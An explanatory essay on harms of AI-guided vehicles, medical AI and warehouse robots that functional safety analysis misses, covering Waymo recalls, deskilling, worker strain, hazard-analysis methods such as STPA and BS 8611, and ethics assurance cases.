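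On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which a car stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. All the affected cars had already received new software.

Another violation followed on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The human check made the outcome worse, because the car would presumably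 have stayed stopped without the wrong answer.

*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, overstates the finding in its headline, since the investigators had not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the article reports that Austin had recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

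By January, the district had counted about two dozen Waymo violations. Waymo's chief safety officer responded that none had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Testing that comparison requires knowing how often Waymo cars and human drivers encounter stopped school buses. Suppose Waymo cars committed 24 of 3,000 total violations, or 0.8%. Their violation rate would be slightly better than average if they made 1% of all encounters with stopped buses, but eight times the average if they made 0.1%.

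In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the new software was on every car. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have lowered the rate of violations, because the period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it.

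Existing safety methods apply better to the school bus incidents than to the blocked ambulances. A car driving towards a child who is crossing the road is a hazardous event that analysts can identify before anyone gets hurt. Methods for dealing with it already exist, although they did not prevent the violations in Austin.

### Closed lanes and crash rates

Authorities elsewhere have also acted on incidents that didn't involve crashes. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026 because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other states too.

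Later that month, the company issued two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. For now, the remedy for the freeway problem is to keep the cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

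Waymo's crash record over a similar period is very good. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
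| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with a benchmark of about 58. Such a small count makes the estimate uncertain, but even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, nearly nine crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo cars also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, seven compared with an expected 93.

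Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the report numbers, so other researchers can check the result. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss many minor crashes. Waymo corrects the benchmark for this only in the second row. If police also miss some crashes in the other two categories, Waymo's advantage in them is larger than the table shows.

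The comparison leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a stopped robotaxi forces two other cars to swerve into each other. Police statistics treat human drivers the same way, so this second exclusion is fair in a comparison of crashes. But it may miss some of the harm from stopping if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do.

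The smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end crashes, with 88 Waymo crashes against an expected 169. Unexpected stops could be part of the reason, but the published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

On present evidence, the benefit from fewer crashes is much larger than the known harm from robotaxis blocking roads. Blocked roads would have to have caused serious injury or death about 55 times over the same distance to cancel out that benefit, and the city's records contain nowhere near that many cases. But the records don't include what happened to patients, and the people who benefit from fewer crashes are not necessarily the people waiting for ambulances. A low crash rate is a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road, but companies are still responsible for clearing the way for fire engines.

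### Colonoscopy before and after AI

An AI system can also affect people's work when it is switched off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and randomised trials have mostly found that doctors detect more adenomas with its help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when doctors who had become used to this help worked without it.

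The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
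| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

Loss of skill is a plausible cause, but the study does not prove it. The study was not randomized, so patients examined after AI was introduced may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. If nothing else had changed, one would expect doctors using AI to find more adenomas than they had before, but the last row of the table shows that they found slightly fewer. This makes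 such explanations more credible, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. The remedy depends on the cause, because attention might recover within days of working without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine comparable patients without it.

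A hospital's incident records would probably not reveal the problem. A doctor who misses an adenoma does not know it, and any resulting cancer may appear only years later. The researchers could detect the change because they knew how many patients had been examined and had a detection rate from before the AI arrived. A hospital that starts recording its rate only after installing AI has no earlier rate to compare it with.

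A functional safety analysis of the AI would not have detected the misses either. The AI was off during these examinations, so it could not have malfunctioned or performed poorly. The manufacturer could test every part of its product and find nothing wrong. The same could happen in the warehouse if workers got used to the truck that always stops and then moved to a site with older trucks.

### Injuries, pace and surveillance at work

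Researchers have studied robots' effects on physical injuries more thoroughly than their effects on psychological strain. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared US Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using injury records that employers must submit to the federal workplace safety agency. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe injuries. The robots take over some heavy and dangerous tasks, while the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive.

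Whether total injuries rise depends on the mix of injuries before the robots arrive. If there were S severe and N other injuries before, the total afterwards is 0.6S + 1.77N, which is lower only if N is less than about half of S. A company could truthfully advertise a fall in severe injuries even if more of its workers were hurt overall.

A functional safety analysis would cover a robot that hits someone, and perhaps deserve credit for some of the 40%. It could not easily cover wrist pain from thousands of quick, identical movements, because every robot involved may have worked perfectly. Employers' records also omit injuries that workers do not report and strain that never becomes an injury.

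Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, found a similar mixture of benefit and possible harm across whole regions. In American areas with a larger increase in robots, injuries fell by about 1.2 cases a year per 100 workers for one standard deviation of additional exposure, but mental health problems and deaths related to drugs or alcohol increased. In Germany, where they followed individual workers over time, robots reduced physically demanding work and disability without a significant effect on mental health.

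The American figures include people who lost their jobs or feared losing them, so working beside a robot may not have caused the mental health problems. The German result suggests that such harm is avoidable, though that may depend on job security or on how much say workers have. Both results are about industrial robots in general, many of which repeat fixed movements and do not use AI.

Surveys measure pace and surveillance more directly, but they rely on what people report. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) interviewed more than 27,000 workers in the EU, Iceland and Norway for *OSH Pulse* (2022). Of these, 52% said digital technology determined the pace of their work, 37% said it increased surveillance, 33% said it increased their workload and 19% said it reduced their autonomy.

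The percentages are of employed people, so they leave out anyone who had already left work because of strain. The questions also covered digital technology in general, from laptops to robots, and the survey took place at a single point in time, so it shows how common these experiences are but not how much AI-guided machines contribute to them. Workers may also be unaware of some monitoring, in which case 37% is too low.

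For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed managers at over 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The managers often reported that the software improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, but their concerns included unclear accountability and inadequate protection of workers' health. Because the survey covered managers, it does not show whether the workers were also more satisfied.

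The warehouse company could learn more about how its trucks affect workers by asking the same workers about stress before the trucks arrive and a year later, and comparing their answers with those from a site without trucks. It should also contact workers who have left. The safety engineers' log would still be useful because it records every stop the truck makes, and frequent stops near the same workstation might explain why the people there feel rushed. But if the log identifies individual workers, it adds to the surveillance the company is trying to measure.

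## Methods for finding hazards that functional safety analysis misses

Surveys and incident records describe harm that people have already suffered. The truck's maker and the warehouse company would rather find hazards before anyone is harmed, but a functional safety analysis starts from events that could injure somebody or cause damage, so it can miss other kinds of harm. Other methods start from a list of ethical hazards, losses people want to avoid, people's values, or a description of everyone the system affects. Threat analysis covers deliberate attacks.

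### BS 8611 and a robot teddy bear

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), with advice on how to reduce each risk and check that the measures work. By contrast, ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as battery charging and unexpected motion but no ethical ones.

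The guide keeps the vocabulary of functional safety but changes the meaning of harm. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental wellbeing, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. The risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. If a worker finds the trucks exhausting but has no diagnosis, the exhaustion is a borderline case under IEC 61508 but would clearly count as an ethical harm.

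Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried this approach on an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories and chats through an online language system. It also has a childminder mode, in which parents can watch, listen and speak through it. The researchers specified these functions, worked out what could go wrong, rated each risk as high, medium or low, and proposed remedies. They found 13 hazards, including these:

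| Hazard | Rating | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | The bear says that it needs to sleep |
| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
| The child can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Childminder mode uses the parents' own voices |
| Parents rely too much on childminder mode | High | Remove childminder mode |
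| Hackers take over the camera and motors | High | Encryption and strong passwords |
| Nobody can reconstruct an accident | High | A secure data recorder inside the bear |

Only two of the 13 hazards, tripping over the bear and an overheating battery, would appear in an ordinary safety analysis of a toy. The most drastic remedy, removing childminder mode, addresses a hazard that does not involve any failure. Parents would rely too much on the camera and microphone even if both worked perfectly.

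The ratings are less convincing. Winfield and Winkle present them as likelihoods, but they reject childminder mode partly because of its consequences. Hacking has the same rating as childminder mode, yet they keep the function and add encryption, so the rating did not determine the remedy. Since the bear doesn't exist, nobody can check how many children would become obsessed with it. At least five of the hazards, including weak security and the difficulty of repairs, were not on the BS 8611 list, so a team that treated the list as complete would have missed them.

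Guide words can help analysts find hazards that are not on a fixed list. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers at a chemical plant use words such as "more", "less" and "late" to ask what would happen if the flow differed from what was intended. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) applies similar words to the difference between what a robot does and what its user expects. This is useful because a robot can follow its design exactly and still surprise people.

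Their trial was a workshop on Ari, a humanoid robot that might help people at home. One assumed function was to offer a video call when the user looked lonely. With the guide word "more", participants imagined a user who gradually lost the ability or initiative to arrange calls herself. They also imagined one who wasn't lonely but began to doubt her own feelings because the robot kept suggesting she was lonely. The second hazard is not in the 2023 edition of BS 8611.

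The workshop produced 21 entries, but many repeat the same hazard for a different function, which leaves about a dozen distinct hazards. BS 8611 did not fully cover two of them. All five participants co-wrote the paper, and no comparison group looked for hazards without the guide words. The trial therefore shows that the method can identify plausible hazards, but not that it finds more than an ordinary discussion would.

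On the warehouse truck, "more" could mean that the truck stops more reliably than workers expect of a vehicle. After a few months they might no longer look before stepping into an aisle. An engineer who only asked how the truck could fail would miss this hazard.

### How STPA works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method from safety engineering that analysts have used in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, including its people and organisations, and not just from broken parts.

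1. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent. The analysts then identify hazards, which in STPA are states or conditions of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends control actions to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and acts on a "process model", its picture of the situation.
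3. For each control action, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They look for causes, such as missing feedback or a wrong process model, and write requirements to prevent them.

These steps don't limit losses to injury and damage. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA for the ethics of AI, gives loss of fairness, assets or reputation as examples. STPA also defines a hazard as a state, such as a workplace that never lets anyone rest, so it can address gradual strain even though no hazardous event occurs.

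### Interviews and trials with machine learning

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who deal with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers introduced STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and discussed it for another ten. They did the same for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method. In FMEA, engineers go through a system's components or steps and ask how each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.

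The practitioners liked the structure of both methods because their own reviews varied from product to product. Many also liked that STPA begins with people and what they could lose. But they found it hard to say where a system ends. Some asked how anyone could draw a control diagram for ecological harm, or analyse a language model that has no fixed use. One ethicist warned that the diagrams would replace social phenomena with inadequate proxies.

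Their other concerns were about their employers. Product teams get credit for launching products, and reviewers who find a risk may have no power to make a team fix it. One product manager described both methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several interviewees worried about who would take part, because outside experts and affected people take time to find and brief. The interviewees had no background in safety engineering, and ten minutes is too short to judge a method, so these interviews are better evidence about obstacles to using STPA than about how well it works.

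In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on tools that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools. They derived six losses from these conversations: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then examined three stages separately.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
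| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining several models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. With both methods, they noticed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might not recognise the words that artists from those groups use. Only STPA revealed that the people responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. The researchers applied FMEA to filters, models and the artist's steps, but not to the teams responsible for the tool.

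Each of the six single-stage analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or roughly 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews. A company building a warehouse truck can afford to pay for that time, but getting the right people to take part would probably cost more.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also examined two medical systems: an alert for blood poisoning in premature babies and a program that adjusts insulin doses. The losses they considered for the alert included an infant's death, loss of patient privacy, and harm to the doctor's reputation or wasted time. A doctor who misunderstood or overtrusted the alerts could misdiagnose a baby even if a test of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable.

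They also found that the same AI can occupy different positions in the diagram. The doctor is in control if she is free to ignore the alert, but if the hospital requires her to follow it, the alert in effect controls her. The same could happen to the supervisor who watches the truck's camera. If he has to explain every unnecessary stop in writing, he may hesitate to press the button, regardless of what his job description says.

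These lists of losses put the company's reputation alongside the interests of users and patients, which is a problem because a company can protect its reputation either by preventing an incident or by hiding it. Analysts should at least mark which losses fall on the company and which fall on other people, so that a measure that protects only the company isn't mistaken for one that protects others.

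### STPA applied to strain in the warehouse

Suppose the trucks bring pallets to stations where workers pack the goods into boxes. A scheduling program, which is outside the safety function, decides when each truck sets off. The following analysis is invented.

| Part of the analysis | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | A packer's mental wellbeing |
| Hazard | For long periods, the packer has no influence over the pace of her work |
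| Controller | The scheduling program |
| Control action | Sending the next truck to her station |
| Unsafe control action | The scheduler sends a truck while two unfinished pallets are already waiting there |

Asking the question in its other forms turns up more problems. If the scheduler sends no truck when she is ready, she has to hurry later. If it sends three together after a quiet half-hour, the average is fine but the next half-hour is too busy. A "peak" setting that someone turns on for a busy morning may stay on all day.

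Several things could cause the unsafe action in the table. The scheduler may count a pallet as finished when the truck puts it down, so its information about the station is wrong. Its developers may have set it to maximise pallets per hour, with no penalty for a queue. The packer may have no way to ask for a delay, or she may have a button that she avoids because using it lowers her bonus. Her manager may see only the daily average, which does not show the bad half-hours.

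The requirement could then be: *The scheduler never sends a truck to a station with two or more unfinished pallets. After a packer presses "wait", no truck sets off for her station for ten minutes, and the request does not appear in any record of her performance.* Engineers can replay a month of orders through the scheduler, including the busiest days, and fail it if they find a single violation. They can also press the button at every station and check the trucks' departures and the performance records.

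In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues turn broad concerns about a driverless regional train into requirements that are either met or not. "Lack of robustness", for example, is too broad to test, so they narrow it to specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain. Where no measurement fits, the requirement can be that a set number of independent experts approve a design decision. The paper warns that a threshold for one component can create false confidence about the whole system.

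That warning applies to the scheduler, because the limits of two pallets and ten minutes are guesses, and the packer may remain exhausted even if the scheduler always stays within them. Someone with a background in occupational health should help set the limits, and the company should ask packers about stress before and after the change. The requirement can also cause new problems. The scheduler has to track when a packer finishes each pallet, which creates a record of how fast she works, so the company should keep only the current count. If trucks held back by the limits queue near the closed aisle, the safety engineers must update their own analysis.

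### Values and impacts: IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42005

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes how developers can turn values into requirements. They first describe how and where people will use the system. Then they ask stakeholders about its benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties it might help or hinder. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The developers rank the values that emerge, with management involved. From these values they derive ethical requirements, and then technical or organisational ones.

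The question about character is a good way to discover loss of skill. Warehouse workers might say that they take pride in handling vehicles safely and would hate to become careless. The value is competence, and the ethical requirement is that workers stay able to avoid a truck that doesn't brake by itself. The company could then derive a practical requirement that IEC 61508 doesn't contain, such as a drill every six months in which each worker must notice an approaching truck and move aside in time.

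The workshops with artists tested a first step similar to that of IEEE 7000, though they were not a trial of the standard. The artists named creativity and accessibility, which an engineer working from a safety standard is unlikely to have listed. However, the researchers wrote the final list and did the analysis themselves, and they acknowledge that the artists' and developers' views reached it only indirectly. Asking people about their values does not give them a say in how those values are ranked. If the packers rank rest above deliveries and the company disagrees, IEEE 7000 makes the disagreement visible early, but someone still has to settle it.

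ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. Much of it is about organising the work, including deciding when an assessment is needed, who carries it out and who approves the result. The assessors describe the system's purpose, data, model, surroundings and foreseeable misuse. They identify the people it affects, record the likely benefits and harms to them along with any countermeasures, and repeat the assessment when the system changes. Organisations that also have a legal duty to assess impacts can combine the two assessments.

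For the truck, the most valuable part of the impact assessment might be the list of people. It could include contract cleaners who come at night, when the trucks move stock between aisles. They aren't in the company's staff survey and may be missing from its injury records too. The truck's maker would not know about them, so the warehouse company has to take part in the assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 helps assessors cover the right subjects, but it has no procedure like STPA's for tracing a harm to its causes. A company could use STPA for the harms the impact assessment identifies as most serious.

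### Ethics in aviation approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made ethics part of its planned rules for AI. Its guidance on machine learning groups an ethics-based assessment with the safety assessment and information security under the heading of trustworthiness, so a company seeking approval for an AI system would deal with all three in the same process.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules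 for each area of aviation.

EASA's slides inviting comments on the proposal include several ethical objectives. Developers should prevent unfair bias in the data and the trained model. A level 2 system should not risk creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating its user, and should have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". A flight assistant that talks to pilots all day could create attachment without ever giving wrong advice.

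A safety authority is asking for this, which counters the complaint that such concerns belong to somebody else. But the objectives are hard to test. Requiring "no risk" of attachment sets the same impossible standard as the German rule that an automated vehicle must not endanger anyone. A developer would need a more definite test, such as a trial in which pilots use the assistant for three months and then fly without it. EASA gathered industry feedback on its work at its 2025 AI conference. Pilots and other users should have at least as much influence as the industry on what counts as unacceptable.

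### Differences between the methods

| Method | Starting point | Especially useful for | Who has to take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BS 8611 | A list of ethical hazards | Known concerns such as deception and addiction | Designers, with users and psychologists |
| EHAZOP | Differences from what users expect | Effects of a robot that works as designed | Users and a facilitator |
| STPA | Losses | Poor coordination between people, teams and machines | Someone who understands the whole system, and those who could suffer a loss |
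| IEEE 7000 | Values | Conflicts between values | Stakeholders and managers with authority |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The system and the people it affects | Groups that other analyses overlook | The organisation that uses the system |
| EASA's assessment | Fixed objectives | Bias, attachment and manipulation | The applicant and the authority |

For the truck, it would make sense to start with the list of affected people, ask them what they could lose, and apply STPA to the most serious losses. BS 8611 could then be used to check for anything forgotten. The requirements and test results from this work can become evidence in an assurance case.

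None of the trials gave the same system to two independent teams, so they don't measure how far teams agree. The comparison of FMEA and STPA comes closest, but the same researcher led both analyses and probably carried ideas from one to the other. Rismani and colleagues accept that the analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their lists.

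There is also little evidence that the methods prevent harm. The trials counted hazards or recorded participants' opinions, and a long list of hazards might contain many unlikely ones. None of the trials followed a product into service to see whether fewer people were harmed.

Researchers could get better evidence from systems whose problems are already known. San Francisco's power cut is a suitable case. In STPA terms, a remote employee's confirmation came too late because hundreds of cars needed help at once, and the loss was emergency services' access. This analysis is easy to write in hindsight, so in a fair test, researchers would give the original design to analysts who had never heard of the power cut. Some analysts would use STPA and others would hold an ordinary discussion, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the problem.

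### Do such lists ever end?

Engineers sometimes object that once harm includes ethical and social effects, an analysis need never end. The truck might affect friendships at work, local wages or the price of warehouse land. The objection has some force against methods that demand completeness. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) asks developers to list everything worth protecting, from eyesight to psychological safety and soil quality, with no filtering at first. But its worked example, a robot in a kindergarten, ends with a rule that objects must stand at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. The rule is sensible, but the example drops the children's psychological safety without giving a reason.

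It is more honest to limit the scope of the analysis at the start. The guide by Rismani and colleagues suggests listing four to six losses and never more than ten. Analysts also draw a boundary around what the designers can influence, which would exclude land prices but include the scheduler. Because a limit of ten will leave out something that matters to somebody, the analysts should record what they excluded and why, so that a packer who disagrees can challenge those choices.

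The overlap between two teams' lists can help to decide when to stop. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, there are about

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

in total. The teams have found 25 different ones between them, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If neither team includes a wheelchair user, both may overlook the same hazards, and the true number will be higher than 30. Still, if the two lists had only two hazards in common, the estimate would be 150, and it would clearly be too early to stop.

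Engineers who follow ISO 21448 don't have complete lists of hazardous scenarios either, but they still consider it worthwhile to look for more.

### Are the ratings arbitrary?

Ratings are a more serious weakness. One practitioner interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said that for some social risks nobody knows whether the probability is 10% or 90%. In FMEA, this could mean a likelihood score of 1 or 9. With a severity score of 8 and a detection score of 5, the product would be 40 or 360, so the same hazard could rank at the bottom or the top of the list. Winfield and Winkle also concede that their assessment is subjective, that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as overtrust, and that the risk may differ between cultures.

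STPA avoids the problem at first because analysts don't estimate probabilities. But a team that finds 47 unsafe control actions and can afford only ten remedies still has to choose which to address. It can begin with those that lead to several losses or are cheap to prevent, and let the people affected choose among the rest. The team can use ratings to decide what to do first, but it should not treat a low rating as proof that a risk is acceptable, since a company could get that result by choosing a lower number.

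The tolerable collision rate in the truck's SIL calculation is also a judgement, but engineers can later compare the predicted number of collisions with the actual number. Ethical ratings can become easier to check in this way if assessors have to say what they expect to happen. For example, they could predict that after six months no more than one worker in ten will step into an aisle without looking, instead of rating overtrust as "medium". An observer could count how many workers do this before the trucks arrive and again six months later, without recording names.

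## Assurance cases that include more than physical safety

By now the truck's maker and the warehouse company would have a SIL calculation, braking tests, a threat analysis, detection rates for different groups and a stress survey. A manager could not tell from any one of these whether the truck should go into service. An assurance case connects them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

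### How engineers build an assurance case

An engineer starts with a claim, for example that the truck stops in time for at least 998 of every 1,000 people who enter the closed aisle. She specifies the software version, the aisle, the lighting and the number of entries a year, because the claim means little without this context. The claim is too broad to prove directly, so she divides it into smaller ones, such as that the camera and brakes work, that the network detects people, and that a loaded truck can stop in three metres. She keeps dividing until she can support each claim with evidence, such as a test report. The argument is her explanation of why the smaller claims together are enough to support the large one.

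An assurance case should also record doubts next to the claim they affect, such as the possibility that everyone in the detection trials wore work clothes and walked upright. Each doubt needs either evidence that answers it or an admission that nobody has answered it yet. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, adopt the view that an assurance case offers "defeasible" reasons for believing a claim, meaning reasons that new information can overturn.

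Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The tree shows what supports each claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example in which evidence sits directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Test results can show that a model failed certain tasks, but the example included no argument that a model which fails those tasks could not carry out a different attack.

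Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and the offshore industry followed after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. ISO 26262 requires them for cars. The top claim in these cases is about safety, but the same structure can support other claims. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) reviews research on cases about security, and *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness, sustainability and accountability.

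People mostly assess the evidence in safety cases qualitatively, according to an earlier review that *Security Assurance Cases* describes, so ethical claims are not ruled out just because they lack numbers. The larger difficulty is that an assurance case can have any claim at the top, whether it is a failure rate or an empty statement such as "The truck respects its colleagues."

### The ethics argument of Porter and colleagues

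Porter and colleagues offer a template whose top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose in its intended context. They define ethically acceptable use as use that no affected group could reasonably reject, an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The word "reasonably" excludes people who object to anything that doesn't favour them. The claim rests on four principles from medical ethics, with transparency as a fifth, supporting principle.

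| Principle | What the team has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Beneficence | Each group that is supposed to benefit really does |
| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm, including psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination |
| Respect for human autonomy | The system does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed |
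| Transparency | People can find out how developers made their decisions and what the system is doing |

The team first lists the groups and the benefits each could receive. For each benefit, it records the type, the likelihood and the importance to that group, and plans how to check that the benefit lasts. It does the same for risks, but records severity instead of importance. The likelihoods of both benefits and risks need evidence because, in the words of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted by Porter and colleagues, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

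Autonomy applies to a smaller set of people, those the system affects directly. The team checks that the system doesn't manipulate or deceive them, that it responds to what they would want it to respond to, that they can give or refuse informed consent, and that they can physically stop it.

This work produces three tables, for benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy. The team reaches the claim about justice in four steps:

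1. It confirms that the claims about benefit, harm and autonomy each hold separately.
2. It compares the tables group by group. No group may bear only risk, a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the team can't remove such a combination, the system should not go into service.
3. It checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities.
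4. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what is left and propose changes, until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to accept the result.

The fourth step adapts "reflective equilibrium", a method associated with John Rawls, in which people move back and forth between their judgements about a case, their principles and the practical facts. Rawls also suggested that people reason as if they didn't know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues think this is too much to expect of a real committee, and recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

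### The robotaxi example

Their worked example is an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The table lists the benefits and risks they mention for each group.

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
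| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, cameras that film them, a model that detects some groups poorly |
| Human taxi drivers | None unless somebody arranges them | Loss of work |
| Workers who develop and run the service | Economic benefits | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Mainly financial | Financial, legal and reputational damage |
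| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified |

On autonomy, they imagine a passenger alone in a robotaxi at night who might not want it to pick up other people, such as a drunken stag party. Sharing rides without considering this would disregard something the passenger cares about. Pedestrians can hardly consent one by one, so a trustworthy regulator may consent on their behalf. People nearby must be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning car, and where nobody can take over, the car must stop safely by itself.

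Comparing the tables reveals two problems. Taxi drivers could lose their jobs and get nothing in return, and pedestrians might bear risk for only a small gain in safety. Inequality could also grow, because disabled passengers would not benefit from a car they cannot use, and residents on low incomes might have to travel further for affordable transport.

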